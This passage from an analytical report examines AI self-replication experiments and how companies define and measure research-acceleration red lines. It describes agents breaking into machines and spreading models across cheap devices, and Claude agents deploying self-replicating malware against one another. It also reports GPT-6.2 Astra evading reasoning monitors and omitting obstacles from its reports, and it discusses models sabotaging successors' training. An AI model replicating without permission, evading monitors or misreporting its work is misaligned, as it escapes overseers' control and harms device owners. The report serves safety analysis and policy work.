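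This task goes well beyond Fudan's, because the agent had to break into the machine by itself. But the runs behind the 81% figure were not self-replication by the Fudan group's definition. Claude and GPT models cannot access their own weights, so the researchers had them install Qwen's instead, as TokenFeed, a technology news site, pointed out. The new system therefore lacked the abilities of the one that made it. The Qwen agent's journey did meet the definition. The rise from 6% to 81% is good evidence that the models became better at breaking in and installing software, which is probably the harder part, but it does not show that Claude can copy itself.

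A separate Anthropic experiment shows how easily the term "self-replication" can mislead. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes three instances of one Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, that had to work on shared software under competing objectives and ended up using self-replicating malware against one another. This is worrying for other reasons, but it falls outside most definitions of AI self-replication because the models did not copy themselves.

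### Anthropic's household devices

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026). Zhou and Freeman concluded from three experiments that small models might be months away from being able to replicate across cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes.

In one test, a model with 9 billion parameters had to get an AI model running on unfamiliar hardware, and succeeded on eight of nine types. In another, the researchers themselves split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes. It ran at only 0.39 tokens per second, or roughly 18 English words a minute. At that speed, a 1,000-token plan would take about 43 minutes to write.

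In the third experiment, the one that made the news, the researchers tested whether a model could carry out the full cycle of finding a device, getting onto it, installing a model and launching the next round. The targets were eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, behind a firewall. GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, reached all eight in four of five trials. It reached seven in the other trial, according to a Chinese press account, 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026). No other open-weight model in the test completed the cycle, although Zhou and Freeman wrote that models stronger than GLM-5.2 could do it too.

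The researchers treated the result as an upper bound on success in the real world because the imitation devices had no login to get past. GLM-5.2 was too large to run on the devices, so it directed the operation from a separate server. According to 华尔街见闻, it installed Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on them, a much smaller and older model. None of the three main results measured whether copies could stay on a device after its owner or a network operator tried to remove them.

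GLM-5.2 therefore did not copy itself. Turning off the server would have stopped the spread, which is why the Fudan group had excluded closed models two years earlier. GLM-5.2 could complete the cycle but was too large for the devices, and the smaller models that might fit could not complete it. Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They called this a rough estimate, and expected that even a successful replicator might take days to double its numbers.

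The reaction was quick and mostly about definitions. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) collected the objections. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, said the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency, and that Anthropic had engineered the set-up to succeed. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and a writer at The Register raised similar points. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor, took the post as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

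Kurtzer is right about self-replication if the term means that a system reproduces itself, and a test with no login to get past provides little evidence about hacking. His complaint about agency is weaker, since GLM-5.2 carried out a long series of steps without human help. Because the set-up was easy, a failure would have been reassuring, but GLM-5.2 passed.

A careful reader could have learned most of this on the first day. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters story, stated in its summary that the researchers had simplified the tests and removed some security steps. But the headlines were about AI that copies itself, the idea that makes this red line so easy to picture, and were too short to explain whose weights ended up on which machine.

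### The same word for different tests

| Test | What counted as replication | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 2024 | A separate, working copy of the whole system on a prepared server | The red line has been crossed |
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | The same, on a target device that the system can access | 11 of 32 existing systems can do it |
| AISI, 2025 | Obtaining weights and resources, getting onto computers and staying there | No credible threat yet, but rapid improvement |
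| Guan and colleagues, 2026 | A worm that spreads between machines and runs AI models on those it captures | A fundamentally new threat |
| Palisade Research, 2026 | A working AI agent on a computer that another agent broke into | No longer purely theoretical |
| Zhou and Freeman, 2026 | A model reaches a device, installs a model there and starts the next round | Small models may be months away |

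In the table, AI crosses the line in 2024, falls short of it in 2025 and approaches it in late 2026. The verdicts differ because the researchers used different definitions, not because models got worse. Each verdict is defensible under the definition beside it.

A usable red line would have to specify in advance whether the copy must be the same model as the original, whether the system must get hold of the machine by itself, how long the copy must survive while people try to remove it, and whether replication still counts if someone asked for it. These conditions are not especially difficult to write down, but strict and lenient versions each have drawbacks. A strict version, with real defences and weeks of survival, would be convincing, but nobody can safely run that test on the open internet. If an agent passed it by accident, the copies would already be loose by the time anyone could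 call it a pass. A lenient version can be tested safely and gives early warning, but critics will say, with some justification, that it only shows an agent installing software.

The earlier rough comparison of a vivid line with a diffuse one used a 95% chance that people would recognise a crossing of the vivid line. For replication, that now looks too high if recognising a crossing means agreeing that it has happened. If the other invented figures stay the same, the vivid line loses its advantage once that chance falls below about 70%.

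### What followed each announcement

No developer or government is publicly known to have paused a model, blocked a release or withdrawn a system in response to the Fudan paper. Doing so would have been difficult anyway, because Meta had released its model in July 2024 and Alibaba had released its own in September, and according to Pan and colleagues, millions of developers were using them when the paper came out. The group proposed training models to refuse requests to replicate and removing material about AI systems from training data, though they admitted the removal would probably damage the models' programming skills.

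Company policies gave replication less weight after the paper. OpenAI demoted it four months later. Live in the Future, a website that compared the test results with company policies, reports that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, left replication out of the ASL-3 thresholds. The Fudan result did not prevent these changes, but there is no evidence that it prompted either company to make them.

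Campaigners did not treat the line as crossed either. The Global Call asked governments to prohibit something that, on the Fudan definition, people could already do with a free download. Presumably the organisers meant something more demanding, such as spreading without permission, but a government that agreed to the wording would still have to decide which systems it covered. Some commentators have since argued that announcing crossings and then ignoring them is worse than having no line, because people learn to expect that nothing will happen.

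Responses to the 2026 tests have so far been mostly commentary. Experts told Live Science that it was too soon to panic about Palisade's results, although one thought the speed of improvement was new. According to 华尔街见闻, the defences Zhou and Freeman suggested include watching for devices that suddenly transfer gigabytes of data and securing cheap hardware better, for instance by banning weak default passwords, as Britain has done. These are sensible precautions against any worm, but they require action from network operators and the makers of television boxes and none from the developer of the model that spreads.

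## Research acceleration: why it is feared and how companies define the threshold

When Anthropic and OpenAI demoted replication, both set a main threshold for research acceleration, in which AI speeds up the research and development that produces better AI. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one with less and less human involvement. Faster research does not harm anyone by itself, so the case for a red line depends on what the research leads to.

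### How faster research could lead to catastrophe

*How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a research note from the think tank Forethought, sets out the argument in some detail. It describes its methods as rough, but most later versions of the argument follow similar steps.

Faster AI research brings every other dangerous capability sooner. If models would otherwise learn by 2031 to guide an amateur through making a pathogen, faster research might move that to 2028. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives special attention to AI research because accelerating it could make all the other threats in the policy "develop very quickly". Forethought adds that some of the worst dangers, such as AI that far surpasses human experts at hacking, persuasion or strategy, may appear only after AI has begun to speed up its own development.

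Acceleration also leaves less time for safeguards. Suppose a company needs 18 months to secure its model weights against a foreign intelligence service. If AI progress triples in speed, its models will improve in that time as much as they would normally improve in four and a half years, and the company will have to protect a far more dangerous system than the one it planned for. AI can help with some safety work, but it can't do much to speed up legislation. Forethought also points out that a company would have to repeat its safety tests more often, and that whistleblowers might not have time to speak up.

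Much of this could happen without outsiders noticing. Companies can now estimate a rival's progress from roughly how many chips it owns, and waiting for new chips and the money to buy them slows everyone down. Rapid progress through better software would remove that delay and make chip counts useless for estimating progress. The models doing the research might also not be on sale. If one of them had harmful goals, it could influence how its successors were trained and tamper with the evidence about whether they were safe. Anthropic considers large AI companies the most likely near-term setting for this kind of sabotage.

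Finally, acceleration could concentrate power. A company that controlled AI workers with more combined output than millions of top experts might gain influence faster than regulators could respond, even if every model did exactly what the company asked. Rivals who feared this would have a reason to cut corners, and they would find it hard to reassure themselves because they could no longer judge the company's progress from its chips.

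The first step is nearly true by definition, and the others need further assumptions. The loss of time matters less if AI speeds up safety work equally, and the concentration of power depends on one company getting well ahead and staying there. But none of the steps requires infinitely fast progress.

### Why the danger is hard to picture

If an AI takes ten minutes to find a bug that would have taken a researcher two days, it has accelerated AI research. It has also saved its owner money and harmed nobody. A company may benefit from thousands of cases like this a week, and no single one marks the point at which research became dangerous.

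Any harm from research acceleration would come later and indirectly, through the technology it helped produce. After an AI-assisted pandemic, for example, investigators would look for the pathogen, the people who released it and perhaps the model that advised them. They would be much less likely to blame the debugging tools that had helped developers build that model three years sooner.

Faster AI research could also bring large benefits, including better medicines and better safety techniques, which makes an outright ban on it much harder to defend than a ban on escaped copies. The same ability to do research quickly can be used to make models more capable or to work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Forethought proposes that, once acceleration is well under way, a company should use more than twice as much computing power running models on alignment as on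 making them more capable.

### The sceptics' case

Many sceptics accept that AI will help researchers but doubt that the help will add up to a dramatic acceleration. Their main reason is that research contains bottlenecks. If AI did some share of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the overall gain would be:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − share of the work automated)

Automating half the work would only double the pace, and automating three-quarters would quadruple it. Real gains would be smaller because AI also takes time to do its share. Forethought estimates that tripling the pace of software progress would probably require AI to automate more than 75% of research tasks. Some of the remaining time is spent waiting for experiments to run, and writing code faster doesn't provide more chips to run them on.

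Ideas may also become harder to find, which matters a great deal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each doubling of software efficiency also doubles the amount of research AI can do on a fixed stock of chips, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. The time needed for later doublings then depends on how quickly the research gets harder.

| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
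|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12 months | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| Twice as much | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2.5 times as much | 12 months | 15 | 18.8 | 23.4 |

In the top row each advance speeds up the next, while in the bottom row progress slows down even though AI does all the research. Nobody knows which row is closest to reality, and the answer could change as researchers use up the easier improvements.

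Data is a third possible limit, because developers have already trained on much of the good human-written text. In mathematics and programming, models can ease the shortage by generating new problems and checking the answers automatically. This works less well when checking an answer requires a slow physical experiment.

AI can also loosen the limit that computing power places on research by getting more out of the same chips. It can make code more efficient, choose better experiments and catch bugs before they ruin an expensive run. The limit would still exist, and Forethought concedes that very rapid progress from software alone "may well never happen".

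Research acceleration could be dangerous even if the feedback loop eventually ended. If research ran at three times its normal speed for two years and then stalled, the world would still have had six years of progress in two. Diminishing returns are a good reason to doubt the most extreme forecasts, but a weaker reason to think that governments and companies would have enough time to respond.

### Anthropic's changing definition

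Anthropic's first research threshold, from October 2024, covered two rather different abilities: doing all the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and dramatically accelerating "effective scaling", the combined growth of computing power and algorithmic efficiency. In March 2025 the company split them into two levels and called the lower one AI R&D-4.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a log of changes to its policy that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the lower level. But it admitted that crossing it was getting harder to rule out with confidence, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

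Two weeks later the company rewrote the whole policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the original version, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's reasoning is that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones could end up setting the pace.

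The rewritten threshold referred to compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year. Readers asked whether this meant doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the rate of progress. In July, the company revised the definition again in version 3.4 and acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

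A model now crosses the threshold if Anthropic determines that either of these is true:

1. Its models could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.
2. AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because of automated AI research.

For the second, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest extended rate it has seen without significant help from AI. Automation must be a plausible cause of much of the increase, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

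If AI speeds up algorithmic research but not the supply of chips, algorithmic progress must more than double for overall progress to double. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. To double its pace, a company must make two years' gains, a factor of 81, in one year. Computing power still contributes only a factor of three, so algorithms must contribute a factor of 27, which would normally take three years. On these figures, Anthropic's twofold threshold is about the same as the threefold increase in software progress that Forethought called extremely dangerous.

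The July revision also covers a case where AI does most of the research but progress stays level because chips have become scarce or good ideas harder to find. Progress would have collapsed without AI, but Anthropic decided that this would not count as dramatic acceleration, since the steady trend might continue. That is reasonable if the purpose is to detect a runaway loop. However, a company in this position could depend heavily on its models, which would create opportunities for sabotage, and still be below the second part of the threshold. Anthropic deals with sabotage under a separate heading, for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings.

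Anthropic's current policy has no equivalent of the old entry-level threshold, although the company says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds. If it had kept the old threshold, it would have had to keep making the judgement it was finding so difficult.

### The wordings compared

OpenAI has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement, and Google DeepMind has two for what it calls machine-learning research and development. The table gives Google DeepMind's wording from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

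| Company and level | What the AI must do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Replace all the company's researchers at up to five times the cost, or plausibly help double the rate of AI progress, with further acceleration likely |
| OpenAI, High | Have the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Be a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
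| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Have contributed to AI progress that is substantially faster than historical rates |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Fully automate the work of any Google team that works on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost |

All three companies combine a test of what a model can do with a test of how fast research is going. The capability test can give earlier warning, because a company can examine a model before using it widely. The speed test measures the danger more directly but can detect it only after it has begun. Google DeepMind gives no figure for "substantially", so an outsider would have trouble showing that the company had crossed its acceleration level.

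Anthropic's threshold looks stricter than OpenAI's because it requires a doubling rather than a fivefold increase. A fivefold increase in overall progress would require algorithms to improve nine times as fast as normal, based on Anthropic's example figures and again assuming that AI does not affect the supply of chips.

OpenAI's threshold comes later than Anthropic's but triggers a stronger response. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development at Critical until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Anthropic promises to delay development as needed if it has a significant lead. If all its competitors have strong safeguards, it promises to delay until its own match theirs. Otherwise, its firmest new obligation at the threshold is an outside review of its risk report, which is mandatory only if the public version leaves out important information.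 Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

### The first model at OpenAI's High level

In September 2026, OpenAI judged that its GPT-6 Astra model was below High for self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the five tests behind that judgement:

- finding the causes of 41 real problems in the company's own research, most of them bugs that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve;
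- writing fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware;
- speeding up the training of a small language model on a single chip;
- improving an existing model within five hours, also on one chip;
- solving 72 machine-learning problems in the style of online competitions.

Astra scored 78.05% on the debugging test, or 32 of the 41 problems. This was a meaningful improvement on the previous model but below the score that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. OpenAI also cautioned that success at training a small model does not show that an AI could design and run training at the largest scale.

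According to OpenAI, the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, met the High threshold 11 weeks later, but its sibling model Sol did not (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI called Astra the first such model that it was "deploying externally", which leaves open whether an internal model met the threshold earlier.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to release a model at the High level once it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, so High is not a red line that stops development or release. Only the Critical level requires safeguards during development regardless of plans for release. For the model that crossed High, OpenAI increased its monitoring, checked the model's alignment and put it on sale. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, praised the company for admitting the crossing but did not expect the precautions to be enough "if it mattered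 most".

That worry has some basis. According to Mowshowitz's account of OpenAI's findings, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its written reasoning in some tests, and more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. A company that relies on AI to do research needs honest reports from it and a way to catch dishonest ones. OpenAI's tests for self-improvement measure whether a model can do research tasks, so these weaknesses would not show up in the rating.

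The tests in the September card also don't directly measure what the definition of High describes, which is the effect on a whole company of researchers. They present separate tasks, several of them small. A model could pass the tests and make little difference to the company's progress if other work were the bottleneck. It could also fail some of them and still save thousands of hours on the kind of work it did well.

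### A trigger that waits too long

The time-based half of OpenAI's Critical level has a built-in delay. The company must see the fivefold speed sustained for "several months" before the threshold is crossed. The amount of progress that accumulates in the meantime is simple to calculate:

ordinary progress before the trigger = months of waiting × speed

If "several" months means six, six months at five times the normal speed equals 30 months of ordinary progress. In OpenAI's example, a new generation of model arrives every four weeks instead of about every 20, so six generations would appear during the six-month wait.

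Forethought proposed an earlier warning threshold, when software progress reaches twice its usual speed. Crossing it would trigger a pause unless strong protections were already in place. The standard version of this threshold requires three years' worth of software progress in 18 months, with AI as a plausible cause. If AI is very likely to be the cause, one year's worth in six months is enough.

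| Test | Time before it triggers | Ordinary progress in that time | Progress beyond the normal pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical level, if "several months" means six | 6 months | 30 months | 24 months |
| Forethought's standard warning | 18 months | 36 months | 18 months |
| Forethought's warning when AI is very likely the cause | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months |

The comparison is approximate because OpenAI's row covers AI progress in general and Forethought's rows cover software progress. Forethought's standard warning allows more total progress before it triggers, but spreads that progress over 18 months, which gives people more time to respond. The long period is meant to avoid mistaking a lucky run of discoveries for a lasting change. Any test of sustained acceleration involves this trade-off between false alarms and delay. Delay matters more when research is faster, because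 at five times the normal speed, a month spent arguing over the data allows five months of progress at the normal rate.

The calculation also favors OpenAI's threshold by assuming that the speed stays at fivefold. If it rose to tenfold halfway through, the total would be 45 months. Progress would also build up before the company reached fivefold speed.

Anthropic's wording partly avoids the problem because the company can act on a doubling it expects but has not yet observed. Forethought's second warning sign, a set of research tasks that a model can or cannot do alone, is also meant for cases where acceleration is so sudden that almost no time passes between double and triple speed. A forecast can arrive in time, but executives who would rather not stop can dispute it more easily than a measurement.

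### The critique of OpenAI's Critical level

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 post on a discussion forum, mainly objects that the trigger comes too late. It estimates that roughly three years of progress would occur before a halt. That is a little more than the 30 months above, but a two-month climb from normal to fivefold speed would account for the difference. The post also dismisses the other half of the threshold, the superhuman research scientist, because a system that met it would already do AI research better than any person.

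Another complaint is that only OpenAI tests its models for self-improvement. According to its safety report on GPT-5.5, outside organisations tested the model's biological and hacking abilities, but none tested self-improvement. OpenAI's September report on GPT-6 Astra includes results from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the security laboratory Irregular, but its section on self-improvement contains only the company's own tests. Outside testing is difficult because the best tests use confidential research and unreleased hardware, but a government could give inspectors access to both.

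The post's third complaint is that nobody can measure the threshold. OpenAI does not define a generational improvement, explain how to compare generations or say how many months "several" means. Even the best-measured trend is uncertain. The post cites an Epoch AI estimate of progress in the efficiency of initial training whose 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, a roughly threefold range.

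The missing definitions are a serious fault, though OpenAI could supply them in a paragraph. The uncertainty in the data is a less convincing argument against this threshold, because a real fivefold change is larger than a threefold range of error and would probably be noticeable eventually, especially to a company with its own records. The post favors Anthropic's twofold threshold, but a doubling would be much easier to miss. Crossing an earlier threshold is generally harder to detect with confidence, so a threshold that is both earlier and more certain would also require better measurements.

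OpenAI can also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards. It must publicly acknowledge the change, stay more protective than the competitor and conclude that the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk. The post calls this clause an escape hatch. Anthropic's commitments also depend on what competitors do, and even Forethought would let a company exceed its proposed speed limit to avoid falling behind a demonstrably less cautious rival. These exceptions are understandable, but companies are most likely to fear falling behind during rapid acceleration.

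The post proposes replacing OpenAI's wording with a rule that development should halt when a model's time horizon reaches two months, as judged by an independent body. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Two months is roughly what a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading machine-learning conference, though the post calls this figure somewhat arbitrary. The threshold would be much more definite than "superhuman", and it could trigger before research had accelerated. However, it would be expensive to test, because someone has to find out how long such tasks take people. A model might also handle two-month projects without greatly speeding up a company that is short of chips.

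OpenAI is not known to have replied. In the comments on the post, one reader asked why development should not stop immediately. The answer was that an immediate pause would be ideal, but politicians would more readily accept a red line that still lay in the future.

### Vague thresholds and minimum safeguards

Vague policies are common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none set numerical limits on the risk they would tolerate or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development.

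The study covers all kinds of risk and predates the 2026 versions of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic has since made its research threshold more precise, with a cost ratio and a worked example of doubling. But a precise threshold is only half of what the study looked for, and over the same period Anthropic gave up its unconditional commitment to pause.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), by Clymer, Duan and colleagues, starts with safeguards instead. The Beijing scientists had said that no AI should improve itself without explicit human approval and help, and the paper examines what meaningful approval would involve once AI does much of the work. A manager who approves thousands of changes without understanding them has little control over the result.

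The paper has two thresholds. At the first, AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development, and the developer should do three things:

1. Make sure that people thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how the company trains and tests its systems, even as AI takes over those processes.
2. Detect AI agents inside the company that seriously misuse its computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs or researching weapons of mass destruction.
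3. Promptly tell the home government about any potentially catastrophic risk that arises from automated research.

At the second threshold, AI could plausibly improve itself rapidly until it had catastrophic capabilities. The developer should then also have security strong enough to stop people and AI systems, inside or outside the company, from stealing its critical software.

These safeguards directly address the fear that acceleration could happen out of sight, because they give managers and governments a better chance of knowing about it. They do less about lost time or concentrated power. A company could follow all four while advancing as fast as it liked. Forethought's list is more demanding and includes outside approval for major decisions and an explicit limit on the speed of development.

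Neither threshold in the paper comes with a number, so companies could argue over "significantly" just as they can over "substantially" in Google DeepMind's wording. But the argument would matter less, because monitoring computing power and informing the government cost little compared with halting development, and a company that started doing so a year too early would lose very little. A company that halted development could lose billions of dollars and its lead, so its managers would have strong reason to contest an unclear threshold.

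## Research acceleration: attempts to measure it

Some of the people who build AI systems doubt that defining an unclear threshold exactly would help. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the source of several remarks about red lines quoted earlier. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate research, what companies would do with such models, and what rules might help.

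Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their most common reasons were that it would amplify every other AI risk and that regulation and human understanding would fall behind. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

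The participants disagreed about whether red lines were a good response, and even supporters saw problems. Field and colleagues call one of these the specification problem: the more exactly someone defines a line, the less it matches the danger. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger, but nobody knows how to test for it. A benchmark score is easy to measure, but a model could reach the score without speeding up research, or speed up research without reaching it. Participants suggested milestones such as 10,000 lines of faultless code, a new training idea that works on a large model, and a time horizon of 40 hours, but a model could pass any of these with little effect on the pace of AI progress.

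The study was small and its sample was not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found some of them by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement, and asked early participants to recommend others. People who agree to spend an hour on this subject probably take it more seriously than most of their colleagues, so the figure of 20 out of 25 does not describe the whole profession. Field also coded the interviews alone, and Claude sorted the answers for the study's charts. The specification problem doesn't depend on the sample, though, and existing measures of research acceleration offer a way to check it.

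### How long a task can AI finish?

METR's time horizon, explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is the best-known measure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a task and records how long they take, then runs each AI agent on the same task six times. Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to that decline, and the time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% success.

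In March 2025, METR researchers including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) put the horizon of the best models at around 50 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

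A 27-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish much faster. A model can also fail at tasks that take a person less time than its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to each task, like a new employee, so a colleague who already knew the project would need less time.

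The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the figures while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that equal multiples of the horizon also differ in difficulty, since going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

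A more serious limitation is that most of the tasks have a clear goal and a checkable answer, unlike much research. METR has begun to add tasks that need judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR to use, and its staff considered none of them useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR nonetheless rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

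Horizons are also much shorter on the work that AI companies actually give their models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data that OpenAI and Google had published. By Faisal's account of the analysis, the task length at which models succeeded 80% of the time was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. Epoch AI reached a similar verdict when it tried six models on its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

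### Timing people instead

A trial of human researchers measures acceleration more directly, since acceleration means people getting more done. In the best-known early trial, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) had experienced open-source programmers do real tasks, and randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each one. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have since improved enormously, so the slowdown no longer applies. The gap between belief and measurement is still a reason to distrust surveys in which researchers estimate their own speed-up.

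Repeating the trial has become difficult. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a later trial in which some developers ran several agents at once. If a programmer starts three agents and answers email while they work, it is unclear how many hours to count toward each task. Developers who rely most on agents may also refuse to join a trial that takes the agents away, which would leave a sample of people who gain less from AI.

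METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) avoids the second problem by giving everyone an AI. In this pilot, METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is the gain over using the older model, not over working without AI. A series of such trials could track each new generation, but a speed-up on one well-defined task may not carry over to the rest of a researcher's job.

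### Asking AI to do original research

An evaluator could test invention directly by asking models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they have not seen. But once a method is public, later models learn about it in training, and the test no longer shows whether they could have invented it. A regulator using such a test as a red line would need a steady supply of unpublished discoveries.

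In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took fresh research questions from two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each paper's central question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for its running costs, additional computing power for experiments, and unrestricted web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

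The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas close to the authors' own, then abandoned them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never changed direction after that. Both left more than half of the budget for running costs unspent. Automated reviewers criticised the papers in every round, and the agents mostly added caveats and carried on.

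The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and two papers is a small sample. However, a repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures. The usual alternative, blind peer review, is cheaper but inconsistent. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Blind review also allows a developer to submit many AI-written papers and mention only the accepted ones.

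Kirgis and colleagues measured something close to full automation, which is much harder to achieve than acceleration. An agent that can do the engineering but cannot choose the research question could still save a team a lot of time.

### The bottleneck formula

How much time it saves depends on the rest of the work. The previous section's formula assumed that AI finishes its share instantly. Suppose instead that AI takes over a share *p* of the work and does it *s* times as fast as people did. If a project used to take one unit of time, the human part still takes 1 − p, and the AI's part takes p/s. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

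speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of the work AI takes over | AI twice as fast | AI ten times as fast | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.90 | 6.90 | 20 |

If the AI works instantly, p/s is zero and the formula reduces to the earlier one, so AI must take over half of the work for a doubling and four-fifths for a fivefold increase. A slower AI must take over a larger share. Forecasts differ so widely because, once AI does nearly everything, a small disagreement about how much work is left for people changes the result enormously, as the last row shows.

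The formula also helps interpret the figures companies publish about themselves. Suppose AI writes 90% of a company's code and coding used to take up 40% of its researchers' time. AI then does 36% of the researchers' former work, and research can be at most 1.56 times as fast. The share of code written by AI also cannot exceed 100%, so it stops being informative just as acceleration may be getting serious.

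Anthropic has published a more useful figure, reporting that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. If coding alone became eight times as fast, researchers' overall speed would double only if coding had taken up at least 57% of their time. In a July METR *Note*, Thomas Kwa argued that under standard economic assumptions the figure implies a more than twofold speed-up for individual researchers. But the eightfold increase overstates the time saved if some of the extra code is work that nobody would have bothered with before, as it may be. OpenAI's figure is even harder to interpret. According to The Decoder, the company's researchers more than doubled their token output with GPT-5.6, but their greater use of the model doesn't establish how much they gained from it.

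The formula fails if its assumptions do:

- **The mix of work stays the same.** When experiments become cheap to program, researchers may run fifty quick ones instead of thinking hard about which five to run. AI has then replaced some of the human part as well, and the gain can exceed the formula's limit.
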